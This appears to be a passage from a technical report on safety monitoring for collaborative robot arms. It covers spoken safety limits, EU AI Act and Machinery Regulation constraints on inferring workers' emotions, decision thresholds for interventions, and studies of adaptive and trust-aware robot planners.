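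The wording of an instruction strongly affects how much area the system marks. For a home gym, it marked 0.83 times the true area when people named a "floormat and weights", but about four times the true area, covering most of the room, when they called it an exercise station. The system only adds areas to the forbidden set, so a misunderstood sentence usually makes the robot too cautious. But a builder has to provide a way to withdraw an instruction, or the robot will gradually run out of places to go.

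The method in *From Words to Safety* (Feng, Zhang and Bansal, 2025) handles a wider range of requests. A language model, GPT-4o, fills in a short form for each sentence, with fields for the type of limit, the object, a distance and maximum speeds. "Move slowly near the sofa" becomes a speed limit around the sofa. GPT-4o filled in the form correctly in 52 of 60 attempts and requested clarification in the other 8. Newer models would probably need clarification less often.

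In simulation, the robot reached its goal without breaking any limit in 90% of runs with speed requests, 80% with distance requests and 60% with vague requests, such as to be "extra careful near stairs". It obeyed the vague requests in every run, and its failures came from running out of time. The simulation used perfect sensing and a static scene, and the robot drove but did not handle objects.

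The form is easy to inspect, which helps if someone later has to explain the monitor's decisions. But it is another fixed list of features, so it can record "keep 1.4 m away from me" but not "don't point the sharp edge at me". Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026), in *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, avoid the form by training a single safety filter that takes the stated limit as an input. They tested it on pick-and-place, table-wiping and block-stacking tasks, which are closer to bench work. The filter reduced violations, and some of the benefit carried over to new limits similar in kind to those it was trained on. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) describes related methods that use spoken corrections to change a motion under way and later as training data.

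Unlike a preference, a spoken limit does not show how much delay the worker would accept to keep it. A worker who asks for 1.4 m of distance may expect this to add one second per part, and might withdraw the request if it added ten. The arm should obey the limit immediately, since doing so only makes it more cautious. The monitor can then record the request as a refusal of the closer pass and, once the worker has seen the delay, ask whether the extra distance is worth it.

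## Which signals may be collected at work, and what the law asks of the robot

Most of the signals described so far are data about a worker, and European Union (EU) law limits what an employer's software may infer from such data. Article 5(1)(f) of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, bans AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, and the rules for enforcing it since 2 August 2026. It applies to both the company that supplies a monitoring system and the employer that uses it. According to *Chapter II*, an online guide to the Act's prohibitions, a breach can cost up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover.

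### What counts as inferring an emotion

The European Commission's guidelines of February 2025 give the ban a broad scope. A workplace is any space where people do assigned work, including a factory, and the ban protects contractors, trainees and volunteers as well as employees. The Commission also interprets emotions broadly, so calling an emotion an attitude doesn't take it outside the ban. The Act's examples of emotions include surprise, which a predictability monitor is meant to detect, and satisfaction, which is close to what a preference monitor measures.

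The ban covers only inferences from biometric data, but the Act's definition includes data that can't identify anyone. Under the guidelines, biometric data include posture, gestures, gait, typing rhythm, eye movements, heartbeat and EEG. The guidelines exclude the content of written text, so a worker's answers on a slider or questionnaire should also fall outside the ban.

Software may also use biometric data to detect physical states such as pain and fatigue, which the Act does not treat as emotions. It may detect an obvious expression or gesture too, as long as it doesn't infer an emotion from it. For example, a broadcaster may count how often its newsreaders smile, but an employer may not use software to infer from a missing smile that an employee is unhappy.

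The same sensors can therefore be lawful or unlawful depending on what the software infers. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) concern a different part of the Act but use the same definition of emotion recognition. In one of their examples, a system tracks the posture, facial expressions, eye closures and gaze of people playing a game to find out what excites or frustrates them, which counts as emotion recognition. In another, a system tracks the same four things in a driver to detect drowsiness or sudden illness, which does not count.

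It is less clear whether the ban extends to intentions. The Act defines emotion recognition as inferring "emotions or intentions", but Article 5(1)(f) mentions only emotions. The Commission reads the two provisions together and applies the ban to both emotions and intentions. The Dutch data protection authority does the same, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act*. The Forum considers the point unsettled because neither the ban nor the recital that explains it mentions intentions.

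The answer matters for robots because many predict where a person's hand will go next. Software that extrapolates the hand's path half a second ahead to avoid a collision arguably infers nothing about the person's mind, and even if it does, it serves safety. Software that predicts from a worker's posture that they are about to press stop comes much closer to inferring an intention.

### The signals at the bench

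The 2025 guidelines give no example of a robot that shares a workspace with people. The assessments below therefore rely on analogy, and an authority or court could disagree with them.

| Signal | Use that looks clear | Use that looks doubtful or risky |
|---|---|---|
| Distance kept | Slowing the arm when the worker is close | Doubtful: treating a larger distance as unease |
| Sudden withdrawal | Stopping the arm | Risky: recording the movement as surprise or fear |
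| Overrides and tugs | Counting them and asking the reason | Risky: judging annoyance from the force of a push |
| Gaze | Checking whether the worker looked towards the arm | Doubtful: inferring attention. Risky: inferring anxiety |
| Facial expression | Detecting drowsiness | Risky: inferring unease or satisfaction |
| Skin conductance, heart activity, EEG | Detecting fatigue or illness | Risky: inferring stress, fear or trust |
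| Slider or questionnaire | Storing the worker's own answer | Risky: using the answers to train a model that reads emotions from the body |
| Trust score | Computing it from the robot's record and the worker's ratings | Risky: computing it from the face or body |

When a worker suddenly pulls a hand away, the movement is obvious, and the robot arm can stop in response without inferring an emotion. If the monitor records the event as "surprise", it infers one of the Act's listed emotions from a body movement. The builder can instead record how fast the hand moved and what the robot arm was doing, and then ask the worker for the reason, so that an answer of "surprised" is reported by the worker rather than inferred by the software.

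A later project can easily undo this separation by training a classifier on both the taps and the movement records to recognise surprise from movement alone. Each kind of data may be lawful on its own, but the classifier would be an emotion recognition system. Several of the trust estimators described earlier learn from this combination of self-reports and bodily data.

Counting overrides and tugs seems to be allowed because the log records only that a work step took place. The guidelines' examples of behavioural data concern how people move, such as their gait. Learning a preference from a push on the arm is harder to classify. The Act's list of emotions does not include preferences, but it is not exhaustive, and liking a motion resembles satisfaction with it. The case for allowing it is stronger if the software uses only the corrected path, because it then learns which motion the worker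 wants without inferring how the worker feels.

Under the guidelines, a university may use software that tracks where students look during an online exam, but not if the software also detects anxiety. A monitor at the bench could likewise check whether the worker was facing the arm before it counts a reach as accepted. Whether it may infer attention is more doubtful, because the guidelines forbid educational institutions to use emotion recognition to infer students' interest and attention. The driver monitor in the 2026 draft also detects a loss of focus, but the draft's examples are drowsiness and illness, which don't cover a worker who has stopped looking up out of habit. Recording "no glance at the gripper in 20 handovers" is therefore safer than recording "complacent".

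Inferring unease from a worker's face is close to a core example of what the ban prohibits. Using skin conductance or heart rate to estimate stress or fear carries a similar risk. The guidelines list "emotional arousal" among the things that exam software may not detect, which would weaken a supplier's argument that arousal is a physical state, like fatigue.

Lawyers could reasonably disagree about whether the ban covers trust. Trust may rest on an unemotional judgement of the robot's record, and it is not among the Act's examples of emotions. But the Commission extends the ban to attitudes and intentions, and a willingness to depend on a robot resembles both. Estimators that use heart rate or skin conductance also rely on signs of arousal, which makes it harder to argue that they measure only a judgement. A supplier should therefore treat a trust score based on bodily data as legally risky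 until an authority says otherwise.

A score computed from the robot's successes and the worker's own ratings avoids this question, but another part of the Act may apply. The Act lists certain uses of AI in employment as high-risk and permits them under strict requirements. DLA Piper's *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI* says the draft test is whether the output materially influences employment decisions, even if a manager makes the final one. Faegre Drinker's *Draft Commission Guidelines on High-Risk AI* notes that a listed system cannot use the exemption for lower-risk tools if it profiles people, for instance by scoring their behaviour. A supervisor who sees that a named worker "overtrusts the arm" could easily count this against the worker as carelessness.

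### How far the safety exception reaches

A builder might reply that the monitor's only purpose is safety, and the European Commission's guidelines give this argument some support. They normally forbid employers to measure anxiety or boredom, but allow it where stress or poor concentration would pose a specific danger, such as around dangerous machines, which can include industrial robot arms.

However, the exception is narrow under the guidelines. It covers risks to life and health but not to property, so it could apply to a part that might fall on someone's foot but not to a spoiled cup of resin. General monitoring of stress remains unlawful, as does measuring employees' well-being or satisfaction. This rules out most attempts to infer perceived safety from bodily signals just to make the robot more pleasant. The employer must show an objective need and consider whether a less intrusive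 method would work. Any use must be limited in time, scale and the people it affects, and the employer may not use the data for anything else, including performance reviews. One safeguard suggested in the guidelines is a written expert opinion on the particular case.

A wristband at the bench would probably fail these conditions. The distance and contact limits already protect the worker from the arm's motion, and the record of tugs and dropped parts gives better evidence of overtrust. The poor accuracy of bodily signals also weakens the legal case, since an employer can hardly call a sensor strictly necessary if most of its alarms are false. The case for a wristband would be stronger if the worker were guiding an arm that carries molten metal, because a lapse of concentration could be fatal.

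There is no further exception for well-intentioned uses. The guidelines allow call-centre staff to use emotion recognition for their own training if the results never reach the personnel department or affect the employment relationship. A supplier might cite this to defend a monitor that only slows the robot's arm and stores nothing. But the guidelines also forbid software that tracks the emotional tone of a team's video calls, even though its usual purpose is to prevent conflict.

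A system that qualifies for the exception is still high-risk, and the employer must tell workers that it is operating. Emotion recognition outside work and education is also high-risk, but Article 5(1)(f) does not ban it. A home robot may therefore be able to infer its owner's mood lawfully, but the ban could still apply to inferring the mood of a cleaner in the same home, because the cleaner is at work.

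### The amendments of 2026

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), adopted in July, amended the AI Act but did not change the wording of Article 5(1)(f). It postponed the high-risk requirements to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as emotion recognition, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. In May, the European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) had found no immediate need to widen the ban on emotion recognition. Member states told the Commission they had too little practical experience to judge the prohibitions.

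An amendment will move the requirements for high-risk AI in machinery into the EU's machinery law. KAN's *Digital Omnibus on AI* describes this change as proposed at short notice and long contentious. The amended Article 2(2) of the AI Act lists the few articles that still apply to such AI, and Article 5 is not among them. Read literally, this would exempt a robot's safety component from Article 5's ban on inferring emotions at work.

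The arguments against that reading seem stronger, though this is also analysis. According to the recitals, the change is meant to avoid overlapping requirements while keeping protection consistent. The Commission must carry specific requirements over into machinery law, and none of them replaces the ban. A monitor that the employer adds separately may not fall under the amended article. A supplier that relied on the omission would risk the Act's highest fines.

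### What the Machinery Regulation requires

The European Union's Machinery Regulation requires manufacturers to reduce workers' stress, but the AI Act restricts measuring it. The regulation will replace the 2006 Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027, and EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) still gives that date after the July amendments.

Section 1.1.6 of the safety requirements in Annex III of the regulation requires manufacturers to eliminate operators' discomfort, fatigue and "physical and psychological stress", or reduce them to the minimum possible. Section 1.3.7 requires that measures against dangerous contact and psychological stress suit the way people and machines share the space. The fast pass at 1.10 m satisfies the distance rule, but it could arguably breach these sections if a slightly wider pass would be much less stressful.

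Section 1.1.6 also covers machines with "self-evolving behaviour" that operate with varying levels of autonomy. Where relevant, such a machine must respond to people appropriately and tell operators "what it is going to do and why" in a way they can understand. An arm that learns clearances from workers' corrections would probably qualify. A learned policy that no longer changes after installation is a less clear case, because the annex doesn't define self-evolving behaviour.

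If this duty applies at the bench, a screen that still shows "bin A" while the arm turns towards bin B would probably breach it. The screen should change before the arm turns and give a reason, such as "order changed". The regulation sets no numerical test of whether a message is comprehensible, but a manufacturer could document the share of workers who correctly name the arm's goal when it stops partway.

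Several other requirements bear on overtrust. Section 1.1.6 requires manufacturers to avoid "monitoring that requires lengthy concentration", which counts against designs that rely on the worker watching the gripper all shift. Section 1.2.1 says that no piece held by the machine may fall. Manufacturers must also remove hazards where they can, guard against those that remain, and only then rely on warnings. They therefore need to fix the gripper before anyone measures whether workers still watch it. They must also plan for misuse that results from "readily predictable human behaviour", and inattention is fairly predictable after months of smooth handovers.

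The regulation also limits what the robot may learn from people. Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings in a way that could create a hazard, even while the machine is learning. The law therefore requires learned preferences to stay within the distance rule. Self-evolving machines must be able to record how their safety software makes decisions. The manufacturer must keep these data for a year and may use them only to show an authority that the machine conforms. A builder who wants to learn preferences from overrides needs a separate log.

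The two laws conflict less than they first appear to, because a manufacturer can make the robot's motion less stressful and check the result by asking workers, without inferring anything from their bodies. However, a supplier that invokes the AI Act's safety exception for a monitor cannot easily tell a machinery inspector that the same monitor is only for comfort. The machinery regulation's list of safety components includes software that ensures safety functions, and the Commission must add requirements for high-risk AI in machinery by 2 August 2028.

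### Data protection and consultation

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to any signal that the employer can link to a particular worker, including an override log. Unlike the AI Act, it counts data as biometric only if they can identify someone, but it also protects other personal data. The Future of Privacy Forum describes a 2022 case in which Budapest Bank used AI to analyse the emotions of employees and customers from their voices. The Hungarian authority treated the recordings as ordinary personal data, but found breaches of the GDPR and ordered the bank to stop analysing emotions. It also required the bank to weigh employees' interests separately because of their subordinate position.

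Consent is a weak basis for collecting these signals, since a worker may not feel free to refuse. The European Commission says that emotion recognition under the safety exception needs consent under data protection law, and that employers must also consult workers or their representatives as national procedures require. Neither consent nor consultation can legalise a system that the AI Act bans. Member states and collective agreements may set stricter rules, so the same monitor may be lawful in one country and unlawful in another.

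### A checklist for choosing signals

1. Write down what the robot will do differently in response to the signal. If the answer is nothing, don't collect it.
2. Try the robot's own log first, then a question to the worker, then a record of what the worker did. Consider bodily sensors only if all of these fail.
3. Name each output after the observed event, such as "hand withdrew", and check that no later model or dashboard turns it into an emotion, attitude or intention.
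4. If the monitor must infer a worker's state from the body, identify the specific danger to life or health, and get a written expert opinion on why less intrusive methods are not enough. Limit who is affected and for how long.
5. Keep individual results away from supervisors and personnel records, and set a deletion date for each log.
6. Consult workers or their representatives before installation, and check national law and collective agreements.
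7. Repeat the review whenever the software gains a new output, even if the sensors stay the same.

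## Turning the signals into interventions

A signal is worth collecting only if it changes what the robot does. The arm at the bench has six main responses, which the table lists roughly from least to most demanding of the worker's time and attention. The times are assumptions, except for the 8 seconds for a question, which comes from the quiz study.

| Response | Typical cost | Signal that calls for it |
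|---|---|---|
| Slow down or smooth the motion | 2 s | The worker pulls back and the reason is still unknown |
| Widen the clearance | 1 s, and a less direct path | Repeated stops, pushes or refusals on close passes |
| Announce the next move | A glance from the worker | The motion leaves the goal unclear, or the plan has just changed |
| Ask a question | 8 s of the worker's time | Evidence about preferences conflicts, or no set of weights fits it |
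| Leave the step to the worker | 20 s of manual work | The failure detector raises an alarm on a task the arm often gets wrong |
| Stop | 30 s, including the restart | A serious problem that no cheaper response would solve |

The response has to fit the cause. When the order changes in mid-reach, the arm should slow down, show "bin B: order changed" on the screen, and only then turn, because slowing down alone doesn't show the worker which bin the arm is heading for. For the close pass, the planner should take the wide path at 1.40 m, since an announcement wouldn't add any distance. When the worker suddenly pulls back and the monitor can't identify the cause, slowing is a reasonable first response. It has little downside and helps a little whether the worker was surprised, felt crowded or doubted the grip. The worker's answer at the next pause can then show what else the arm should change.

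Overtrust is harder to deal with because the worker feels fine. Smoother motion or a reassuring message would make them more comfortable and probably less watchful. The monitor should show the arm's limits instead. For example, it could weigh each cup so that the worker sees the failures, and display "18 of the last 30 pours were correct" next to the cups. It should also report the problems that the software corrects. If the arm regrips every loose part it detects without reporting it, the worker sees an almost perfect record and has little reason to watch for the loose parts it misses. The same display can help with undertrust. If a worker tugs at every part, it can show that 270 of the last 300 handovers succeeded.

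Asking workers is most useful when no set of preference weights explains what they do, and the log can be used to choose the question. Suppose workers stopped 12 of 300 passes, and the arm was carrying a sharp-edged bracket in 10 of the 12, although brackets make up only a fifth of the parts. If brackets made no difference, only two or three of the stops would have involved one. The screen can show two versions of the same pass, one with the edge turned away, and the worker can choose between them or write in another complaint. Until an engineer adds the edge's direction to the planner's features, the arm can slow down whenever it carries a bracket.

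### When an alarm justifies a response

The monitor usually supplies only a probability $p$ that something is wrong, so the builder has to decide how high $p$ must be before the arm responds. Let $F$ be the cost of a needless intervention and $M$ the cost of a missed problem. Intervening wastes $F$ with probability $1-p$, and doing nothing costs $M$ with probability $p$. Intervening is therefore cheaper on average when

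$$p\,M > (1-p)\,F, \qquad \text{that is, when} \qquad p > \frac{F}{F+M}$$

Suppose a needless slowdown wastes 2 s, and a startle that slowing would have prevented leads to 40 s of lost work. The losses are in the ratio 1 to 20, so the arm should slow down when $p$ exceeds 1/21, or about 5%. A needless stop wastes 30 s. If carrying on through a problem that calls for a stop wastes 60 s, the ratio is 1 to 2 and the threshold for stopping is 33%. These losses cover only discomfort and disruption. Injury risk doesn't belong in this formula, because the arm must stop whenever the distance or contact rule requires it, whatever the monitor estimates.

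The probability that an alarm is correct depends heavily on how rare the problem is. Suppose the worker is uneasy in 2% of 1,000 cycles, and the monitor detects 85% of the uneasy cycles (its sensitivity) and stays silent in 85% of the others (its specificity).

| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Worker uneasy (20 cycles) | 17 | 3 |
| Worker at ease (980 cycles) | 147 | 833 |

Only 17 of the 164 alarms are correct, so an alarm raises the probability of unease from 2% to about 10%, which is above the threshold for slowing down but well below the one for stopping. If the arm stopped for 30 s at every alarm, the bench would lose 82 minutes over the 1,000 cycles (a little over three shifts), and the 17 correct stops would save only 17 minutes of disruption, at 60 s each. If it slowed down for 2 s instead, the bench would lose 5.5 minutes and the 17 correct slowdowns would save about 11 minutes,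 at 40 s each, so slowing is worthwhile.

The monitor would need a specificity of about 96.5% to justify stopping at each alarm. Two alarms in a row would also be enough if their errors were independent, because they would raise the probability to 40%, but the errors rarely are independent. For example, a hot afternoon that causes one false alarm from a skin sensor will probably cause the next one too. The assumed 85% is also optimistic, given how poorly estimators of unease and trust have performed on people they were not trained on.

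The formula assumes that a correct intervention takes no time and always works. If every slowdown adds 2 s and only half of them prevent the startle, slowing saves time on average only when $p$ exceeds $2/(0.5 \times 40)$, or 10%. The monitor in the example would barely meet that threshold. A builder therefore needs to measure how often each response helps as well as how often the alarm is right.

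The same calculation shows when the worker should check the arm's work. If a missed failure is ten times as bad as a check, the worker should check when the chance of failure is above 1/11, or about 9%. With the failure detector described earlier, a handover fails 32% of the time after an alarm and 7% of the time without one, so the worker needs to tug only after an alarm. A pour fails 74% of the time after an alarm and 30% of the time without one, so someone should weigh every cup. The two tasks therefore need different rules, though a worker who trusts the arm equally for both would probably prefer a single rule.

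A threshold can also make the arm erratic. If $p$ hovers around 5%, the arm will slow down in one cycle and not in the next, and the worker may find it less predictable than if it had never adapted. Using a lower threshold for speeding up again than for slowing down prevents most of this switching.

### Dividing the work between the two gates

The decision gate can handle responses that take time or change the plan. It can reject a close pass in favour of a wide one, hold a plan until the screen shows its goal, ask the worker a question, or leave pouring to the worker. The action gate handles slowing, keeping clear and stopping, which must take effect within a fraction of a second.

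A check before the motion starts cannot detect what goes wrong later. In *Harnessing Embodied Agents*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) compared a system that also monitors execution with five alternatives over 1,000 randomised trials in simulation. Methods that filtered plans in advance did equally well at that stage, but they detected none of the violations that arose during execution because they don't check again once the robot has started. The monitored system detected 61.3%. In conditions that drifted during execution, it still let unsafe actions continue in 22.2% of cases, compared with 100% without it. The sudden replan at the bench also happens after the initial check. The decision gate approved a reach to bin A, so the switch to bin B has to go back through the gate as a new plan.

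Kim and colleagues recommend that the monitor send the gates a description of where the risk is instead of a single number. From a risk score of 0.7, the action gate can't determine which part of the motion to change, so it can only slow the whole reach. If a 3-second reach passes close to the worker for 1 second, halving the speed throughout adds 3 seconds, while halving it only near the worker adds 1 second. Over 300 handovers, slowing the whole reach adds 15 minutes, compared with 5 minutes for slowing only near the worker. A spatial margin is also a distance, which an engineer can check with a tape measure.

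Researchers have already built a limit of this kind for startle. The Expectable Motion Unit, which Lagomarsino, Lorenzini and colleagues describe in *PRO-MIND* (2024), relates people's involuntary movements to the robot's distance and speed. It caps the speed at each distance so that the estimated chance of such a movement stays at or below a chosen level, such as 15%. The action gate can enforce that cap without estimating what the worker is feeling.

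Strict checks can together cause needless stops, even if each one is reasonable. Suppose four independent checks each block 5% of acceptable handovers. Together they block $1 - 0.95^4$, or 18.5%, which is about 56 of the 300 handovers in a shift, compared with 15 for a single check. Safety margins also add up. If the perception software, the planner and the monitor each add 0.2 m for the same uncertainty about where the worker's hand is, the arm stays 0.4 m farther away than it needs to.

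Kim and colleagues propose coordinating the gates. In their example of the child and the hot pan, a decision gate with a fixed rule against hot objects near children rejects the plan, and the robot freezes while still holding the pan. With coordinated gates, the keep-out zone moves with the child, and the decision gate lets the robot continue as long as the action gate can maintain a distance of 1.0 m instead of 0.3 m. The robot slows down and puts the pan farther from the child. The decision gate rejects the plan or asks for help only if the action gate finds no safe motion.

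This example is hypothetical, and the 1.0 m is illustrative, not a measured burn distance. The same scheme would also work for the bracket at the bench. A wider zone on the side the sharp edge faces would let the arm turn the bracket round and deliver it, whereas a rule against sharp parts near people would block every handover.

### Why the signals may only tighten physical limits

A monitor that can widen a robot arm's protective distance could also narrow it, and there is a commercial reason to allow this. A worker who is watching the arm is less likely to walk into it, so a fixed distance seems wasteful while the worker is paying attention.

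Lagomarsino and colleagues built a system that does narrow the margin. A camera estimates how directly the worker's head faces the gripper, as an attention level $\Lambda$ between 0 and 1. It also estimates mental effort $\zeta$ from how often the worker looks at the robot, how long they look at the task, and how often they recheck the instructions. The robot stops within one distance of the person and bends its path to stay outside a second:

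$$d_{stop} = 0.40 - 0.15\,\Lambda, \qquad d_{comfort} = \max\,(d_{stop},\; 0.40 + 0.60\,\zeta)$$

with both distances in metres. Full attention therefore cuts the stopping distance from 0.40 m to 0.25 m, and high mental effort widens the comfort distance to as much as 1 m. A glance at the robot affects both formulas in opposite ways. It counts as awareness in the first, so the robot may come closer, and as wariness in the second, so the robot plans to keep farther away.

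Twenty-four people each worked through ten boxes with this system. The researchers then replayed the recorded human movements in simulation with two methods that only slow the robot down.

| Method | Task time | Smallest distance, average |
|---|---|---|
| Bends the path, stopping distance depends on attention | 221.5 s | 0.36 m |
| Slows down as the person gets closer | 283.5 s | 0.30 m |
| Expectable Motion Unit, 15% limit | 236.7 s | 0.29 m |
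| No person present | 220.8 s | – |

The adaptive robot was 22% faster than one that slowed as people came closer, and almost as fast as a robot working alone. This is a substantial productivity argument for loosening the limits, but most of the gain probably came from the robot's freedom to leave its path. On average it stayed farther from people than robots using the other two methods, which a smaller stopping distance cannot explain. Parma and colleagues saw a similar advantage when they let a simulated arm swerve. The comparison also somewhat favours the adaptive robot, because the recorded people could not adjust their movements to the other two methods.

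The strongest reason against loosening is reliability. ISO 13849-1, the standard for safety-related control systems, grades a safety function by its average probability of dangerous failure per hour. Performance level d, which the 2011 edition of ISO 10218 required by default, allows less than one such failure per million hours. If an attention estimator were right in 99.9% of handovers, far better than any estimator described so far, it would still make an error about every 27 hours at 300 handovers per eight-hour shift. If every error let the arm come too close to someone who wasn't looking, the function would fail about 37,000 times as often as the standard allows. The comparison is rough, since the standard mainly counts faults in the control system and not misreadings by a working classifier, but the worker would be in the same danger either way.

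Errors in the other direction are much less serious. If the monitor wrongly classifies the worker as distracted, the arm slows down and loses 2 s. An uncertified signal can therefore add margin to the certified limit and later remove that margin, but it must never go below the limit. At the bench, the monitor may vary the passing distance between 1.09 m and 1.40 m at full speed, so the arm can adapt without anyone having to certify a trust or attention estimate.

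Lagomarsino and colleagues suggest something similar for future work. They would add a term for the person's awareness to the braking distance in the ISO specification. They also plan to use safety-rated sensors such as laser scanners, which their experiments didn't include.

### What happened when robots adapted

Planning a robot's motion around people can improve both comfort and speed. Lasota and Shah (2015), in *Analyzing the Effects of Human-Aware Motion Planning on Close-Proximity Human-Robot Collaboration*, had people do a joint task with a robot that planned its motion around them and with one that took the shortest path. With the adaptive robot, people finished 5.57% faster and kept 15.1% more distance from it. Concurrent motion increased by 19.9%, and the robot's idle time fell by 17.3%. People reported feeling safer and more comfortable. This is good evidence for responding with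 wider clearance, but the robot adapted to where people were working, not to an estimate of how they felt.

The second experiment in *PRO-MIND* did use such estimates. The same 24 people handed objects to a robot that sorted them for recycling, under three conditions. In one, the robot took the fastest permitted motion along a fixed path, and in another it took the smoothest. In the third, it changed its path as before and chose among 15 timings between fastest and smoothest. A chest strap measured the average time between heartbeats every 30 seconds. When that time fell sharply, which the software treated as stress, the robot switched to a slower and smoother timing. When the time between heartbeats rose, the robot sped up. A camera that monitored for frantic movements and self-touching could trigger a slower timing sooner.

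| | Fastest | Smoothest | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boxes per minute | 2.17 | 0.47 | 1.64 |
| Errors per box | 0.27 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Heart-rhythm index of mental effort | 0.54 | 0.30 | 0.36 |

People found the adaptive robot safer and more comfortable than the other two, and less frustrating than the smoothest one. Eight people said the robot came too close when it kept to a fixed path. More than half said the smoothest robot was unnecessarily slow, while only three said the adaptive robot was too slow and one said it was too fast.

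The fastest robot's lead in output may disappear once errors are taken into account. If each error spoiled one box, the fastest robot and the adaptive robot both produced about 1.6 good boxes a minute. The researchers also counted a person's failure to place an object in time for the robot as an error, and a faster robot leaves people less time to place it.

The experiment doesn't show that the heart and camera signals were needed. The adaptive robot started from the eighth of the 15 timings, and the researchers compared it only with the two extremes. A robot that stayed at the eighth timing throughout might have done just as well. The adaptive condition also changed the path, so the gain in comfort may have come from the extra clearance. Researchers should test the adaptive robot against one with a sensible fixed speed and the same path planning before anyone puts a chest strap on a worker,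 which would be legally risky in the EU anyway.

Preference-based tuning needs no body sensors. In the pouring study, Campagna and colleagues tuned the robot's motion using only people's choices between versions. To keep the robot 0.6 m from the body, for example, the software drew a circle of that radius around the person and moved any part of the path inside the circle to its edge. To choose each new version, the algorithm balanced settings close to those the person already liked against settings for which it had little data. The whole process took sixteen pours per person, so a builder could run it once for each worker when installing the arm.

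Campagna and colleagues didn't test whether people worked better with the tuned motion than with a standard one. They also propose replacing the questions with a continuous trust score, a weighted sum of the behavioural indicators, so that the robot could judge its own adjustments. They haven't yet tested this during live work. The score would again be a single number, which gives an action gate little information, and all the doubts about the classifier behind it would still apply.

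Announcing movements in advance has had a more modest effect. LeMasurier, Bejerano and colleagues (2021), in *Methods for Expressing Robot Intent for Human–Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspaces*, had 84 people sort blocks opposite a two-armed Baxter robot that signalled which arm it was about to move. Three signals used light: eyes on the robot's screen, lights on its arm, and an LED bracelet near the gripper. The other three were movements: turning the head, twitching the elbow, and opening and closing the gripper. A seventh group saw only a short pause.

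People rated how much they noticed each signal on a seven-point scale. The light signals scored 5.0 and the movements 4.9, which was not a significant difference, while the pause scored 2.9. The bracelet scored highest, at 5.8. When people circled the source of the signal on a picture of the robot, 86% of the marks in the bracelet group were in the right place, compared with 22% for the elbow twitch, where more marks were on the gripper than on the elbow. A movement used as a signal is easy to confuse with the robot's ordinary work.

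Noticing the signal didn't make people faster or significantly improve their sense of understanding what the robot was doing. Ratings of how noticeable and understandable the robot was explained almost none of the variation in task time. With 12 people per group, the study could have missed moderate effects. The robot also followed a fixed routine and never changed its plan, so people had little need for a warning. The sudden replan at the bench is a better test of an announcement. There, a light near the gripper would catch the worker's eye, but it would need a different colour for each bin to be useful.

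LeMasurier and colleagues left out sound because factories are noisy. Lights and screens also fail when the worker is looking down at the assembly. In *Improved Mutual Understanding for Human-Robot Collaboration*, Grushko, Vysocký and colleagues (2021) instead use a haptic device to tell the worker the robot's planned path by touch. They were concerned that workers become anxious when a robot changes its path and approaches without warning, as happens in the replan.

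None of these studies documents a robot on sale in late 2026 that changes its behaviour according to estimates of predictability, preference or trust. *PRO-MIND* and the pouring study both used the researchers' own adaptive software on a commercial arm, the Franka Emika Panda. The two-gate design by Kim and colleagues is a proposal. Manufacturers may use such signals without publishing the details, so a buyer who sees "adapts to the operator" in a brochure should ask which signal the robot uses, what it changes in response, and which limits the software cannot alter.

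### Explaining an intervention

A worker who doesn't know why the arm slowed down may think it is faulty. Xu, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogue based Interactive Explanations for Safety Decisions in Human Robot Collaboration*, propose answering workers' questions from the same record that the safety controller uses. At each step, the software stores the state of the person, robot and surroundings, the chosen behaviour, and the safety constraints that were active. It can then answer three kinds of question:

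- To "Why did you stop?", it names the constraint that triggered the stop.
- To "Why didn't you continue?", it names the limit that continuing would have broken.
- To "What if I step back?", it changes the worker's position in a copy of the recorded state and runs the same safety checks again.

In one example, a forklift blocks the view of a construction robot carrying a steel beam. If the robot's confidence in its view falls to 0.52, below the minimum of 0.6, it slows down and can give that as the reason. This is more reliable than having a language model compose a plausible explanation afterwards, because the reason comes from the values that caused the behaviour.

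A builder should watch the what-if question most closely. Xu and colleagues require every hypothetical to satisfy the unchanged safety limits, so a worker cannot relax them by asking. In their dialogue, however, the robot offers to continue if the worker guides it from within 1 m, while in another of their examples a robot stops when a worker comes within 1.5 m. Guided operation may have its own certified limits, but the system should offer it only if an engineer has approved that mode for that place. So far the scheme is a rule-based prototype that nobody has tested with workers.

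Signals about people are harder to explain than a blocked camera. If an alarm has a 10% chance of being right, the explanation "I slowed down because you were uneasy" would usually be wrong. It would also state an inference about the worker's emotions, and EU law restricts such inferences. "I slowed down because your hand moved back quickly" is accurate and lets the worker correct the monitor. For a learned preference, the screen could show "wide pass, because you stopped two close passes this week", with a button to undo it. The record should also include interventions that nobody asks about, so that an engineer can find the rule that causes most of the needless slowdowns.

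### Planners that try to change trust

All the responses so far change the robot's behaviour to suit the person. A planner can also choose the robot's actions for their effect on the person's trust. *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* presents a planner of this kind for clearing a table of three plastic bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass. As the robot reaches for an object, the person can let it continue or take over. The planner estimates trust from what the person does and looks for the order of objects that earns the most points:

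| Object | Robot succeeds | Robot fails | Person takes over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Can | 2 | −4 | 0 |
| Wine glass | 3 | −9 | 0 |

A planner that ignored trust went for the glass first, and many people stopped it. The trust-aware planner moved the bottles first and left the glass until last. In the online experiment, people using the trust-aware planner took over from the robot 54% less often for the can and 31% less often for the glass. With a real robot and ten people per group, they never took over for the can and did so 71% less often for the glass. Average reported trust did not differ significantly between the planners, so the benefit came from people trusting the robot more when it reached for the glass.

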